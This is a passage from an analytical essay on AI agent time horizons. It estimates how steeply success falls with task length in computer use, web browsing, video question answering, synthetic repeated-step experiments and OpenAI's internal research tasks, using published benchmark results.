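| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A success rate of zero has no finite log odds, so the groups have to be combined before calculating a slope. GPT-5.5 completed 10 of the 46 tasks under 90 minutes and 5 of the 62 longer ones, which gives log odds of −1.28 and −2.43. If typical tasks in the two groups take 40 and 150 minutes,

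β = (2.43 − 1.28) / log₂(150/40) = 1.15 / 1.91 ≈ 0.60

The same calculation gives about 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.92 for MiniMax M3. With so few successes, each estimate has a standard error of at least 0.3, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

*OSWorld 2.0* describes completion as collapsing on longer tasks. The zeros in the last row could come from a sudden limit or a gradual decline. On GPT-5.5's fitted curve, success on a four-hour task is about 5%, and an agent with that success rate would fail all 17 tasks about 40% of the time.

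The old and new benchmarks together cover a much wider range of task lengths. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the best result on the newer benchmark, where the median human time is about 48 times as long. Its log odds of success fell by 2.97 over 5.58 doublings of task length (log₂ 48), a slope of 0.53 per doubling. METR warns that combining benchmarks this way is unreliable because their tasks differ in ways other than length. For example, OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to satisfy about 27 separate checks per task, so it may be stricter as well as longer.

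Still, the estimates from these sources mostly lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. They suggest that success falls with task length about as steeply in computer use as in software, or slightly less steeply. The main difference is that any given success rate corresponds to shorter tasks in computer use.

### Whether the gap remains

If the slope is 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's scores imply a 50% horizon of about 16 minutes on OSWorld 2.0 and 21 minutes on OSWorld-Verified. The two estimates would differ much more if the slope were 0.3 (4 minutes and 2 hours) or 1.2 (32 minutes and 10 minutes).

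Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks is about 12 hours, which is 34 to 45 times longer than the computer-use horizons of 16 and 21 minutes calculated with a slope of 0.6. Computer-use horizons have grown from around a minute and a half to around 20 minutes, but the gap between the two domains is probably still about as large as METR found in 2025.

The exact ratio is very uncertain. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for the software horizon is by itself consistent with a gap of about 14 to 250 times. Using Claude Opus 4.8's own software horizon would probably show a wider gap, because it is a newer model than Claude Opus 4.6. The gap would also be wider if Xie and colleagues had timed people who knew the programs, because the original OSWorld times would have been shorter.

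Click errors explain the gap less convincingly in 2026 than they did in 2024. *OSWorld 2.0* reports trouble reading or locating items on the screen in 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts but only 20% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models completed almost the same number of tasks. GPT-5.5 avoided much of the clicking by working mainly through code and files in 71% of tasks. These percentages come from labels that GPT-5.5 itself assigned and people then checked.

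The benchmark's developers instead blame lost instructions, missed messages and a failure to check finished work. They find agents weakest when a task depends on information that is hidden or changing. This would make long tasks harder, since they contain more to remember and more chances for something to change. However, the raw scores offer only limited support for this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.6% of the tasks that required it to infer unstated information, compared with 14% of all tasks. The developers based their conclusion mainly on reading through the agents' attempts and judging what caused each failure.

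They also argue that their results do not match METR's, because tasks that are short for people are often hard for agents. Only 11% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for the five models in that comparison, while 44% were hard. But this is mostly evidence that the agents have a short horizon. An agent with a 16-minute horizon should fail many half-hour tasks, and success still falls as tasks get longer.

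Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% of the available points because the scoring gives partial credit. Treating 54.8% as its success rate would raise its horizon from 16 minutes to close to two hours. Later results are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure and a similar set-up. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both measures, but it gives agents direct access to a command line and uses a different model to judge the work and play the user.

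### Independent searches and dependent steps

Long web tasks differ in whether their parts depend on each other. In one task from *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, GPT-5.4 researched ten surgeons and compiled their details in a table, earning full marks in 93 steps. Ten people could have looked up one surgeon each, so by METR's definition most of this is a set of short tasks. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 can't be divided so easily, because the agent needs the policy before it can classify the receipts, and the receipts before it can complete the form.

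Success can fall with length whether a task's parts are independent or dependent, but partial credit distinguishes the two. In the next example, each part has a 95% chance of success, but in the dependent task, one failure also makes every later part fail.

| Task | All 10 parts correct | All 20 parts correct | Average credit, 10 parts | Average credit, 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 60% | 36% | 95% | 95% |
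| Dependent steps | 60% | 36% | 76% | 61% |

On an all-or-nothing score, doubling the number of parts lowers the log odds of success by about 1 in both cases. The slope would look steep even though no individual search became harder. An agent can also repeat one failed search without redoing the others, whereas correcting an early mistake in a task whose steps depend on each other may mean starting again from that point.

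OSWorld 2.0's results look more like those of dependent tasks, because partial credit also falls with length. The five models' average credit was below 30% on 44% of tasks under half an hour, 57% of tasks between half an hour and two hours, and 76% of tasks over two hours. Longer tasks may also contain harder parts, which could cause the same drop.

*Odysseys* also measures efficiency by dividing each task's score by the number of steps. This measure falls with length even for a perfect agent, since full marks give 0.033 per step over 30 steps but 0.011 over 93. It is useful for comparing agents on the same task. A 100-step attempt takes Claude Opus 4.6 about half an hour. To estimate how quickly success falls with task length in browsing, researchers would need success rates for tasks grouped by how long they take humans, and would need to separate independent searches from steps that depend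 on earlier ones.

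## Video understanding, where length barely predicts failure

In software, mathematics and computer use, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. On questions about videos, success depends so little on length that METR left the Video-MME benchmark out of its main comparison. Length here means the video's running time rather than the time a person needs to answer, so this result is not directly comparable with those from the other domains.

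### Running time and answering time

A typical video benchmark gives a model a recording, a question and several possible answers. Many models can't take in a whole video, so they receive still frames from it. METR found no readily available data on how long people take to answer such questions, so for Video-MME it used the videos' running time instead.

A video's running time can differ greatly from the time a person needs to answer a question about it, because a person can skip through the video. One example question in *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of videos at least half an hour long, is "What happened at 29:30?" A person could answer that in under a minute, however long the video runs. Summarising the same video might mean watching most of it. The ratio of running time to human time depends on the question, so no single correction converts one into the other.

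### The slope on Video-MME

*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) includes three four-option questions for each of 900 videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model tested, answered 81.7% correctly for videos under 2 minutes, 74.3% for videos of 4 to 15 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

Correcting for a 25% guessing rate turns the first and last scores into 75.6% and 56.5%, or log odds of 1.13 and 0.26. With typical lengths of 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is

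β = (1.13 − 0.26) / log₂ 45 = 0.87 / 5.49 ≈ 0.16

This is well below METR's cut-off of 0.25. Each group has 900 questions, so chance would typically move the slope by no more than 0.05, which is too little to explain the gap. The same calculation gives 0.16 to 0.18 for the other three commercial models in the study.

Even the slope of 0.16 may overstate the effect of length. Fu and colleagues note that the long videos have more reasoning questions, which are harder than questions about recognising an object or action. Gemini 1.5 Pro also received one frame per second for short and medium videos but only one every two seconds for long ones. Adding subtitles, which supply some of the missing information, raised the scores to 84.5% and 77.4% and reduced the slope to 0.09.

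### Why 1,000 minutes is not a horizon

METR extrapolated from Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores that its success would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The longest videos in the benchmark last an hour, and because the slope is so shallow, a small error in the scores can move the 50% point by many hours. On the curve calculated above, the model's raw score falls to 50% at about 50 hours. Scoring two points lower on the long videos would move that to 20 hours, and scoring two points higher would move it to 157 hours.

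Guessing also accounts for much of that distance. Corrected for guessing, the 50% horizon is only 2.4 hours. The corresponding 80% horizon is about 20 seconds, more than 400 times shorter, so the 50% figure is of little use for judging how reliable the model is on any particular video.

Video length also has a practical limit. According to Wang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle videos of up to 10 hours, but its public interface accepted only one hour. The model could not have processed a 1,000-minute video, and its scores on shorter videos would not have revealed this.

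### The length of the relevant clips

Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so the length of the relevant part might predict success better than the running time. METR tested this on CG-Bench, which has videos of 10 to 80 minutes. Annotators marked the clips that contain the answer to each question (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *CG-Bench*). The clips last 19 seconds on average, and most questions need only one.

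METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 CG-Bench questions. The success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points with each doubling of clip length, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point drop to a 0.3-point rise. The interval includes zero, so the result is consistent with no relationship. The questions have about seven options, and after a correction for guessing, the estimated drop corresponds to a slope of about 0.04. The steep end of the interval corresponds to a slope of only 0.10.

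This result may not reflect how hard it is to find the relevant parts of a long video. Chen and colleagues tested models on whole videos and on the relevant clips alone. What appears to be the same model METR used scored 33.4% on whole videos and 48.3% on clips, while METR's run scored 48.7%. If METR's model saw only the clips, it never had to find them, and the test shows only that longer clips are no harder to understand.

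Models have trouble finding the clips. GPT-4o scored 58.3% on clips and 45.2% on whole videos, while people scored 92.2% and 90.3%. Part of GPT-4o's drop probably comes from frames it never saw. For whole videos, Chen and colleagues gave it 128 evenly spaced frames. In a 70-minute video, these are 33 seconds apart, so a 19-second clip would include none of them about 40% of the time. People who saw only 128 frames scored 59.9%.

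In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 55.6% on videos of 10 to 20 minutes to 49.4% on videos longer than an hour. This decline is surprisingly small given how much the model misses in long videos.

### LVBench and LongVideoBench

METR reports that video length barely affects success on LVBench either. This is limited evidence, because the videos range only from 30 minutes to about two hours, which is two doublings. For a model near the middle of its curve, a slope of 0.16 would lower the raw score by about 6 points over that range, which is easy to miss. A slope of 0.6 would lower it by about 22 points, so the LVBench result is evidence against a decline as steep as the one in software.

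*LongVideoBench* covers nearly seven doublings of video length. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on it with different limits on the number of frames. The model received at most one frame per second, so raising the limit did not give it more frames from the shortest videos.

| Maximum frames | 8–15 seconds | 15–60 seconds | 3–10 minutes | 15–60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71.4% | 73.7% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
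| 64 | 71.4% | 76.7% | 61.4% | 55.8% |
| 256 | 71.4% | 76.7% | 69.1% | 60.9% |

The model scored 19 points lower on the longest videos than on the shortest when given 16 frames, but only about 10 points lower when given 256. Questions have four or five options, so if guessing gets 22% right, the slope falls from 0.14 with 16 frames to 0.08 with 256. Nearly half of the apparent effect of length therefore came from the frame limit, and more frames might have reduced the effect further. GPT-4o also did better on videos of 15 to 60 seconds than on those of 8 to 15 seconds, and METR notes the same reversal for most models.

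The type of question affected accuracy about as much as the length of the video. In Wu and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o averaged 71% across the categories of questions about a single moment and 63% across those about how several moments relate. Its lowest score was 44.3%, on putting more than three scenes in order.

### Footage and reasoning steps

METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps. A question has roughly the same form whether the video lasts a minute or an hour. In Video-MME, questions average 11.5 words for short videos and 14.5 for long ones. One question requires a model to connect a man's injury at 3:35 with his reappearance at 27:30. The two scenes are 24 minutes apart, but the reasoning would be the same if they were two minutes apart.

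When every step of a task must succeed, each extra step lowers the chance of finishing. A longer video may not add steps the way a longer program usually does.

A measurement by Fu and colleagues complicates METR's explanation. They asked annotators to find the shortest set of clips that would convince a person that an answer was right. The median length was 26 seconds for short videos and 891 seconds for long ones, a 34-fold increase, so questions about long videos do require much more footage. Using these lengths instead of running times gives a slope of 0.17, almost the same as before. The explanation therefore works only if taking in 15 minutes of relevant footage is barely harder for a model than taking in 26 seconds.

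That is plausible, because something similar happens with text. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that AI systems can quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. Most of the human time goes on reading, which a model does very fast. Even accurately measured human time can therefore be a poor guide to difficulty when people spend most of it taking in material.

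To test METR's explanation, researchers would have to vary the length of the video separately from the number of moments a question depends on. They could write questions that depend on one, two, four or eight moments and ask each about a short and a long version of the same video, with the same number of frames per minute. If METR is right, success will fall as the number of moments rises but be about the same for the short and long versions.

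Existing data could provide a first check. Wu and colleagues had annotators mark every moment that a LongVideoBench question refers to. *WorldMM* (2025), which presents a memory system for video agents, sorts 1,534 LVBench questions by whether they need less than 30 seconds of footage, 30 seconds to 5 minutes, or more. Sorting by footage alone would not be enough, though, because one long scene may involve fewer steps than ten short ones.

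Scores by question type on LVBench only loosely fit METR's explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 72.8% of questions about a specific detail and 58.6% of questions asking for a summary. Summaries require combining more moments, but they also require more footage, so either could explain the gap. The gap is also uncertain because the published percentages suggest that LVBench has only about 58 summary questions.

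### Whether the curve is still flat

Models have improved a lot since the Video-MME results of 2024. In June 2026, Wizwand's *SOTA Long Video Understanding benchmarks and papers with code*, which compiles published scores, listed a system called AVP at 81.9% on the long videos, matching Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the short ones. LLM Stats' *LVBench*, a similar compilation, ranked Kimi K2.5 first on that benchmark with 75.9%, well below the 94.4% that Wang and colleagues report for people.

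A high score on long videos doesn't show that the curve is flat. AVP's slope is 0.13 if it scores 90% on the short videos, but 0.27, above METR's cut-off, if it scores 95%. Near the top of the scale, a few points make a large difference in odds, so both scores must come from the same system. The data should not be hard to collect, since researchers still use the benchmark's length groups, as *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) does. Among the older models, METR found that the relationship between length and success weakened as scores rose, much as it did on GPQA Diamond.

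TimeScope, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to isolating running time. Its developers insert clips of about 5 to 10 seconds into videos of one minute to eight hours and ask about the clips. In *TimeScope*, Willison describes a chart in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed at about 100% until the videos reached 20 minutes. Video length therefore doubled more than four times with almost no failures, as METR's explanation predicts when only the irrelevant footage grows. Accuracy stayed level only up to that point, so it would be a mistake to assume the same result for videos of several hours.

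Multiple-choice questions may also hide a decline. Chen and colleagues argue that models often eliminate wrong options from a general impression of the video. This could work as well on an hour of footage as on a minute, and the standard correction for random guessing doesn't account for this. On LongVideoBench's longest videos, GPT-4o scored 36% from a single frame, well above the 22% expected from guessing. TIGER-Lab's *VideoEval-Pro Leaderboard* uses questions from four long-video benchmarks, rewritten so that models must give a short answer instead of choosing one. Grouping those scores by video length would show whether the curve is still flat without answer options.

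Models' success at finding a single detail probably still changes little as videos get longer, at least up to the limit of what a model can take in. There is too little evidence to say whether this also holds for questions that combine many moments.

### When a length measure deserves a horizon

Software has a similar case in SWE-Lancer, where the price of a freelance job did not significantly predict o1's success. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to require much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where success does fall as tasks take humans longer. A price may reflect the client's budget or urgency as well as the amount of work.

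The evidence that price barely predicts failure is weaker than the evidence for clip length. The CG-Bench interval rules out all but a very shallow slope, whereas the correlation with price is not significant, which could still hide a moderate slope. METR suggests reporting the share of the total available money that a model earns, or its percentage of successes, instead of a horizon in dollars.

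It makes sense to calculate a horizon from a measure of length only if the measure rises with the time people need and success falls clearly as it increases among otherwise similar tasks. The horizon should also lie within the range of lengths that researchers have tested. Running time is unsuitable on Video-MME because it doesn't track human time closely and because success falls too gradually as videos get longer.

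Timing people on the same questions could change this conclusion. If people take 2.7 times as long to answer questions about the long videos as questions about the short ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores give a slope of 0.6, the same as in software. If they take more than 11 times as long, the slope is below 0.25, and a percentage score for each group of videos is more informative than a time horizon.

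## Experiments that make the same task longer

Benchmarks compare different tasks of different lengths. METR's eight-hour tasks require different knowledge and tools from its three-second ones, so the fall in success can't be attributed to length alone. An experiment can isolate the effect of length by adding steps to one kind of task and keeping the rest fixed. Zhao points out that the data behind time horizons never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't be used to tell whether an agent grows more likely to fail as it works or whether longer tasks are harder from the start.

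### The simplest prediction

The formula for repeated actions in computer use applies to any task with n steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability q regardless of what came before, and one error ruins the task, its chance of success is

p = qⁿ

Here q is the chance that a step succeeds. An agent with a q of 99% completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 49% of 70-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks.

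The 50% horizon in steps is ln(0.5)/ln(q), where q is the accuracy per step. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the horizon, but the improvement would be hard to detect on a short test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress appear to be slowing while horizons keep growing exponentially.

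If each step fails independently at the same rate, doubling the number of steps turns a success rate of p into p², which lowers the log odds of success by ln(1 + 1/p). The drop is 0.75 from a success rate of 90%, 1.10 from 50% and 2.40 from 10%, so the curve steepens as tasks get longer. Its slope per doubling never falls below ln 2, or 0.69, but METR's slope for software tasks is 0.6. If steps increase in proportion to human time, independent errors at one fixed rate therefore can't produce the software curve, though a mix of easier and harder tasks can.

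### Errors that cluster, build up or get repaired

The prediction changes if errors are not independent or if the agent can correct them. The table compares four invented agents.

| Pattern of errors | 10 steps | 70 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps fail, independently | 90% | 49% | 0.7% |
| Half of runs have a 0.1% error rate, half 1.9% | 91% | 60% | 30% |
| The error rate rises by 0.028 points with every step | 98% | 50% | 0% |
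| 1% of steps fail, but the agent repairs nine errors in ten | 99% | 93% | 61% |

In the second row, the average error rate on each step is still 1%, but the errors cluster in the error-prone runs. More runs therefore have no errors, and success on long tasks is much higher. Correlation between errors alone does not make success collapse, but a rising error rate does, as in the third row, where the rate also averages 1% over the first 70 steps. When errors are repaired, success falls more slowly with task length, because only unrepaired errors count.

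### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests whether a model can keep repeating simple steps without a mistake, with no need for planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models went more turns without an error. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. That implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn or less. At a steady 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

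Accuracy on individual turns also declined during a run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a perfect record, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and also found it in more realistic agent benchmarks such as WebShop, a simulated online shop.

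Self-conditioning can't explain why a run fails under the strict scoring, because the run has already failed by the time its first error can affect later steps. It matters more in ordinary work, where an agent could notice a mistake and recover. If one error makes others more likely, recovery becomes harder.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped the models that did not reason.

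In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column is calculated from qⁿ, which assumes that errors are independent.

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 |
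| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not process more than six words. The lengths GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached differ by a factor of five, but their implied accuracy per word differs by only about 0.04 percentage points. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the lengths are out of date, but the arithmetic that links length to error rate still holds. This test depends less on order than most long tasks do, because a model can sum a long list in separate groups.

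### Accuracy cliffs

If a model repeated one operation with a fixed error rate, its chance of getting all n repetitions right would be qⁿ, where q is its chance of getting each one right. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three tasks of adjustable length. In one, the model moves every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. In another, it adds two long whole numbers. In the third, it multiplies strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table, while tracking a factor that applies to the whole string.

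The experiments used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, though not every model did every task. Most points on the curves are based on 100 problems, with ten problems in each prompt. The models had no access to tools.

On all 19 curves, success stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than qⁿ. It collapsed at lengths of around 7 to 344 symbols, depending on the model and task. The models can take in 100,000 or more tokens, far more than these strings require, so lack of room was not the main cause.

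Hou and colleagues describe the drop with a per-symbol error rate that is multiplied by a constant factor for each symbol added to the string. The fitted factors range from 1.003 to 1.10. With a factor of 1.05, the per-symbol error rate in a 40-symbol string is 2.7 times that in a 20-symbol string. A model that gets 90% of 20-symbol strings right would then get 57% of 40-symbol strings right. If its errors were independent and equally frequent at both lengths, it would get 81% of the 40-symbol strings right.

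The exact shape remains uncertain because three other formulas for a cliff fit about as well, and one fits better on 14 of the 19 curves. The cause is also uncertain. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at one position disturb others, but their error rate depends on the string's total length, not on the position within it. Scoring each position separately would help show whether models make more errors late in a string or handle every part of a long string less accurately.

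These cliffs are steeper than the curves from METR's suite partly because every string of a given length is about equally hard.

### Which part of the work fails

A single score can't show which ability fails. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three abilities: recognising that a record has appeared before, processing the current record, and carrying a counter forward.

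As the number of steps grew, the model got worse only at recognizing duplicates. The counter made no errors, and processing of the current record stayed roughly stable. The model got no worse at recognizing records that had appeared a fixed number of steps earlier. The extra errors came from duplicates of records that had first appeared many steps earlier, and from new records that the model mistook for duplicates.

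Even a carefully controlled extension can change what the agent has to do. In a longer task, a record can reappear 200 steps after the agent last saw it. That can't happen in a 50-step task, so the longer task contains a harder kind of step. This is a different mechanism from a model getting worse at the same kind of step as the task goes on.

Adding irrelevant text between the steps made the counter fail in every repetition but had much less effect on processing. When Serval listed the codes already seen, recognition improved somewhat. Repeating the rules before each step did not stop recognition from failing within 25 steps in every repetition. The rate of recognition errors fell as Qwen3 models grew from 8 billion to 14 billion to 32 billion parameters.

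### Extending tasks in four domains

The experiments so far use artificial tasks and give no comparison between domains. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They collected more than 3,100 attempts at over 700 tasks, and ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in all four domains.

The experiments lengthen tasks in two ways. The first is to add steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before changing a file or an extra filter in a database query. The second is to join separate tasks into one. For example, in one combined web task, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order each cost.

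The robotics results are the most detailed. Two simulated arms move coloured cubes, and the model writes the full list of movements before either arm starts. The table gives average success over three runs at four increasing task lengths.

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

Independent errors would not cause such a sudden fall. If the second level needed twice as many steps as the shortest, GPT-5-mini's success would drop from 93% to 86%. For success to drop to 41%, the second level would need about twelve times as many steps as the shortest. The percentages are consistent with only 27 attempts per cell, so the differences between the middle rows could be due to chance, but the first drop is too large to be explained by chance.

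One recorded failure suggests a reason. The model sent an arm to pick up a second cube while the arm still held the first. A task with one cube doesn't test whether the model would release one cube before picking up another. Because the model plans everything in advance, it can't detect and correct the mistake.

In the other domains, Wang and colleagues report that success on web tasks collapses after very few extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks stays moderate for longer before also dropping sharply. This ranking is hard to interpret because an extension adds different amounts of work in different domains. Joining another web task may add eight or more actions, while an operating-system extension typically adds one or two checks. Plotting success against the minimum number of actions each task requires, which Wang and colleagues define, would be a fairer comparison.

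The choice of starting tasks also exaggerates the early fall. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a preliminary run, and some of those successes were probably lucky. If the model really solves each of three web tasks 80% of the time, it will solve the combination 51% of the time even if joining them adds no difficulty. Its success rate would then appear to fall from 100% to 51%.

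Still, some failures seem to come from length. In one web attempt, the agent found the total of a cancelled order, then left the page without reporting it. It kept returning to the order history and leaving again until it ran out of its 60 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute many failures to poor plans and forgotten instructions, and argue that larger models alone will not fix them. Their experiment can't test that prediction because it used two models from about the same time.

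### Software, web research and documents by duration

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compare domains on a larger scale but do not lengthen individual tasks. They wrote 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three domains and four ranges of estimated human time. Ten open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 attempts. Using the same models and scaffolds in every domain removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between published benchmarks.

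The scores below are averages over the ten models with the simpler scaffold and include partial credit. The slopes are rough calculations that treat these scores as success rates and assume typical times of 3 minutes for the shortest group and 3 hours for the longest, a span of 5.9 doublings.

| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
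| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Averaging over strong and weak models flattens all three curves, and partial credit changes them further, so the slopes are not comparable with METR's 0.6. The order of the domains is more informative. Success falls by far the most in software and hardly at all in document processing.

Success may fall faster with task length in some domains because the number of actions grows faster with the time a person would need for the task. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. Reading a long document, like watching a long video, adds minutes for a person but few actions for an agent. If each call had an independent 5% chance of ruining the task, success would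 be 74% after 6 calls and 36% after 20.

The steep fall in software is also largely due to the weaker models. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, Kimi K2.5 fully solved 82% in software and 79% in web research, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 12% in software and 68% in web research. GLM-4.5 Air was weaker in web research, where it solved 50%, compared with 77% in software. So success in a domain can appear to fall steeply for one model but not for another.

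Eight of the ten models tested by Khanal and colleagues declined more slowly than independent errors would predict, although they too conclude that success declines faster. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long as the shortest ones, so the prediction is the short-task success rate raised to the fourth power. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, solved 74% of the short tasks and 63% of the longer ones, compared with a prediction of 30%. An average over easy and hard tasks naturally falls more slowly than this formula predicts. The result does not rule out a rising error rate within each task, because no task appears at more than one length.

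The second scaffold gave models a notepad whose contents reappeared on every turn. It helped none of them on the longer tasks and lowered the scores of six, by as much as 0.14. As in Serval's experiment, text meant to help the model could do harm. Scores may also have fallen on long tasks partly because each attempt ended after 120,000 input tokens or when the agent kept repeating the same call.

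### Steps and human time

Step counts don't convert directly into time horizons. If a person needs five seconds to look up and add each number, the 2,176-word list that GPT-5 can process with 80% success would take that person three hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's software tasks was 25 minutes. An hour of programming may depend on two or three decisions rather than the hundreds of nearly identical steps in an hour of addition.

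Tools also change the results. Hou and colleagues disabled them to study the model itself. An agent that can run code could shift a million letters with a one-line program, so its success on that task would hardly depend on length. The cliffs are more relevant to work that an agent can't hand over to a program, such as judging one document after another.

Artificial tasks may also leave out what makes real ones difficult. Making an addition task longer adds more problems of the same kind, while a longer software project brings design choices and interactions between parts that a short one lacks. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks can be more forgiving too, since a programmer can often see from a failed test what to fix.

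Zhao proposes an experiment between these extremes, in which researchers would run agents repeatedly on nested portions of the same real task and insert errors into some of the runs. In a software project, the portions could cover the first one, two and four hours of a person's work. Comparing runs with and without an inserted error would show how often agents recover. Repeating the experiment in other domains would show whether added length reduces success more in some kinds of work than in others.

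## Success by task length in real work

Users give agents whatever work they need done, including tasks that nobody has timed or checked for clarity. OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at tasks from their own research staff, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. At OpenAI, success falls with task length about as steeply as on METR's suite, but it drops to 50% at a much shorter task length. Both companies' figures cover only AI research and related engineering, so they can't show how the fall differs between occupations.

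### How OpenAI judged success

In a September 2026 post, OpenAI charted monthly success rates from January to July for tasks from its research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classified whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", without timing anyone. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

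These success rates include tasks where a person helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's 18 November update instead gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI also changed its methodology, so the rates in the two posts don't form a single series.

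### A slope from two bands

The November update gives March and October success rates for two ranges of task length. The other values in the table are calculated from those rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

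The calculation assumes that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each band. These lengths are one doubling apart, so the slope is simply the difference in log odds:

β (March) = ln(0.23/0.77) − ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.21 + 1.90 ≈ 0.69

β (October) = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.16 + 0.62 ≈ 0.46

METR's 0.6 lies between the two values. Agreement this close could easily be accidental, because two points always fit a line exactly and can't show whether the true curve bends. The percentages are also rounded to whole numbers, and that alone means the March slope could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.77 and the October slope anywhere from 0.42 to 0.50.

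If each band contained 200 tasks, the October slope would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the apparent flattening since March could easily be noise. With 2,000 tasks per band, the flattening would be just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance.

The slope also depends on where tasks fall within the bands. The October slope is 0.54 if tasks cluster around 2.5 and 4.5 hours, and 0.36 if they cluster around 2.5 and 6 hours.

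Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the slope even more. Suppose the classifier couldn't determine the outcome of a fifth of the longer tasks in October but could for all of the shorter ones. If all the uncertain tasks had failed, success in the longer band would be 28% instead of 35%, and the slope would be 0.78. If they had all succeeded, success in that band would be 48% and wouldn't fall with length. The outcomes of long tasks are probably harder to determine, since they may take days to confirm.

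The difference in horizon is much larger than these uncertainties. On METR's newer tasks, the best public models have a horizon of about a working week, 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI's agents in October. The success rate of OpenAI's agents was below 50% even in the shorter band, so no plausible slope would raise their horizon to a full day.

### Monitoring runs and writing inference code

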